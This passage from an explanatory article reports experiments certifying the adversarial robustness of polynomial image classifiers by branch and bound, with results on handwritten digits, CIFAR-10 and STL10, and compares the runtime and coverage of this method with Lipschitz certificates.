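| Handwritten digits, 4 | 0.026 | 0% | 59.7% | 92.9% | 94.8% | 69 |
| Handwritten digits, 4 | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 1/255 | 0% | 23.3% | 44.4% | 44.6% | 136 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 2/255 | 0% | 1.4% | 25.4% | 27.5% | 89 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 1/255 | 0% | 19.5% | 45.5% | 46.7% | 275 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 2/255 | 0% | 0.5% | 16.5% | 30.5% | 224 |
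| STL10, 4 | 1/255 | 0% | 14.7% | 21.7% | 21.9% | 2,481 |

Where the upper limit is 0%, the attack succeeded on every image, so there were no robust images for the certifier to verify. These networks had no robustness training, and a change of 0.3 per pixel is large.

The method also works for NCP models. For one of degree 2 with 25 hidden units, it certified 76.2% of the digits at ε = 0.026, out of a possible 76.4%. High degrees are a much bigger obstacle, because interval arithmetic errors accumulate with every multiplication. For fully connected networks on digits, the method certified 88.0% out of a possible 91.1% at degree 5 with 81 hidden units, but only 0.6% out of a possible 91.6% at degree 8 with 70 hidden units.

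For comparison, Abad Rocamora and colleagues quote results for β-CROWN, a leading verifier for ReLU networks at the time. It certified 77.4% out of a possible 90.1% on a ReLU network with about as many weights as the degree-5 network, and 73.5% out of a possible 91.1% on one matched to the degree-8 network. Larger images also make certification harder. For small degree-4 networks trained on STL10, the certified share at ε = 1/255 rose from 4.8% to 17.9% when the researchers shrank the images from 96 to 32 pixels on each side.

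### One input at a time

The experiments do not include Lipschitz bounds, so they don't show how many of these images a Lipschitz certificate would have covered. But a method that examines only the neighborhood of one input has a clear advantage, since steep slopes elsewhere can't weaken its result. Branch and bound also returns an adversarial example when it rejects an image, whereas a failed Lipschitz certificate leaves open whether one exists.

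The disadvantage is that each new image needs its own slow computation, which proves nothing about other images. At 50 seconds per image, certifying 10,000 handwritten digits takes about six days on one processor, and at 275 seconds the degree-4 CIFAR-10 network would take about a month. A Lipschitz constant may also take hours to compute, but it applies to every input in the domain, and each certificate then takes almost no time.

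For networks of degree 3 or more, it makes sense to apply the Lipschitz certificate to every input first, then run branch and bound on the inputs it fails to certify. For a single bilinear layer and Euclidean distance, the exact calculation is fast enough to use on every input.
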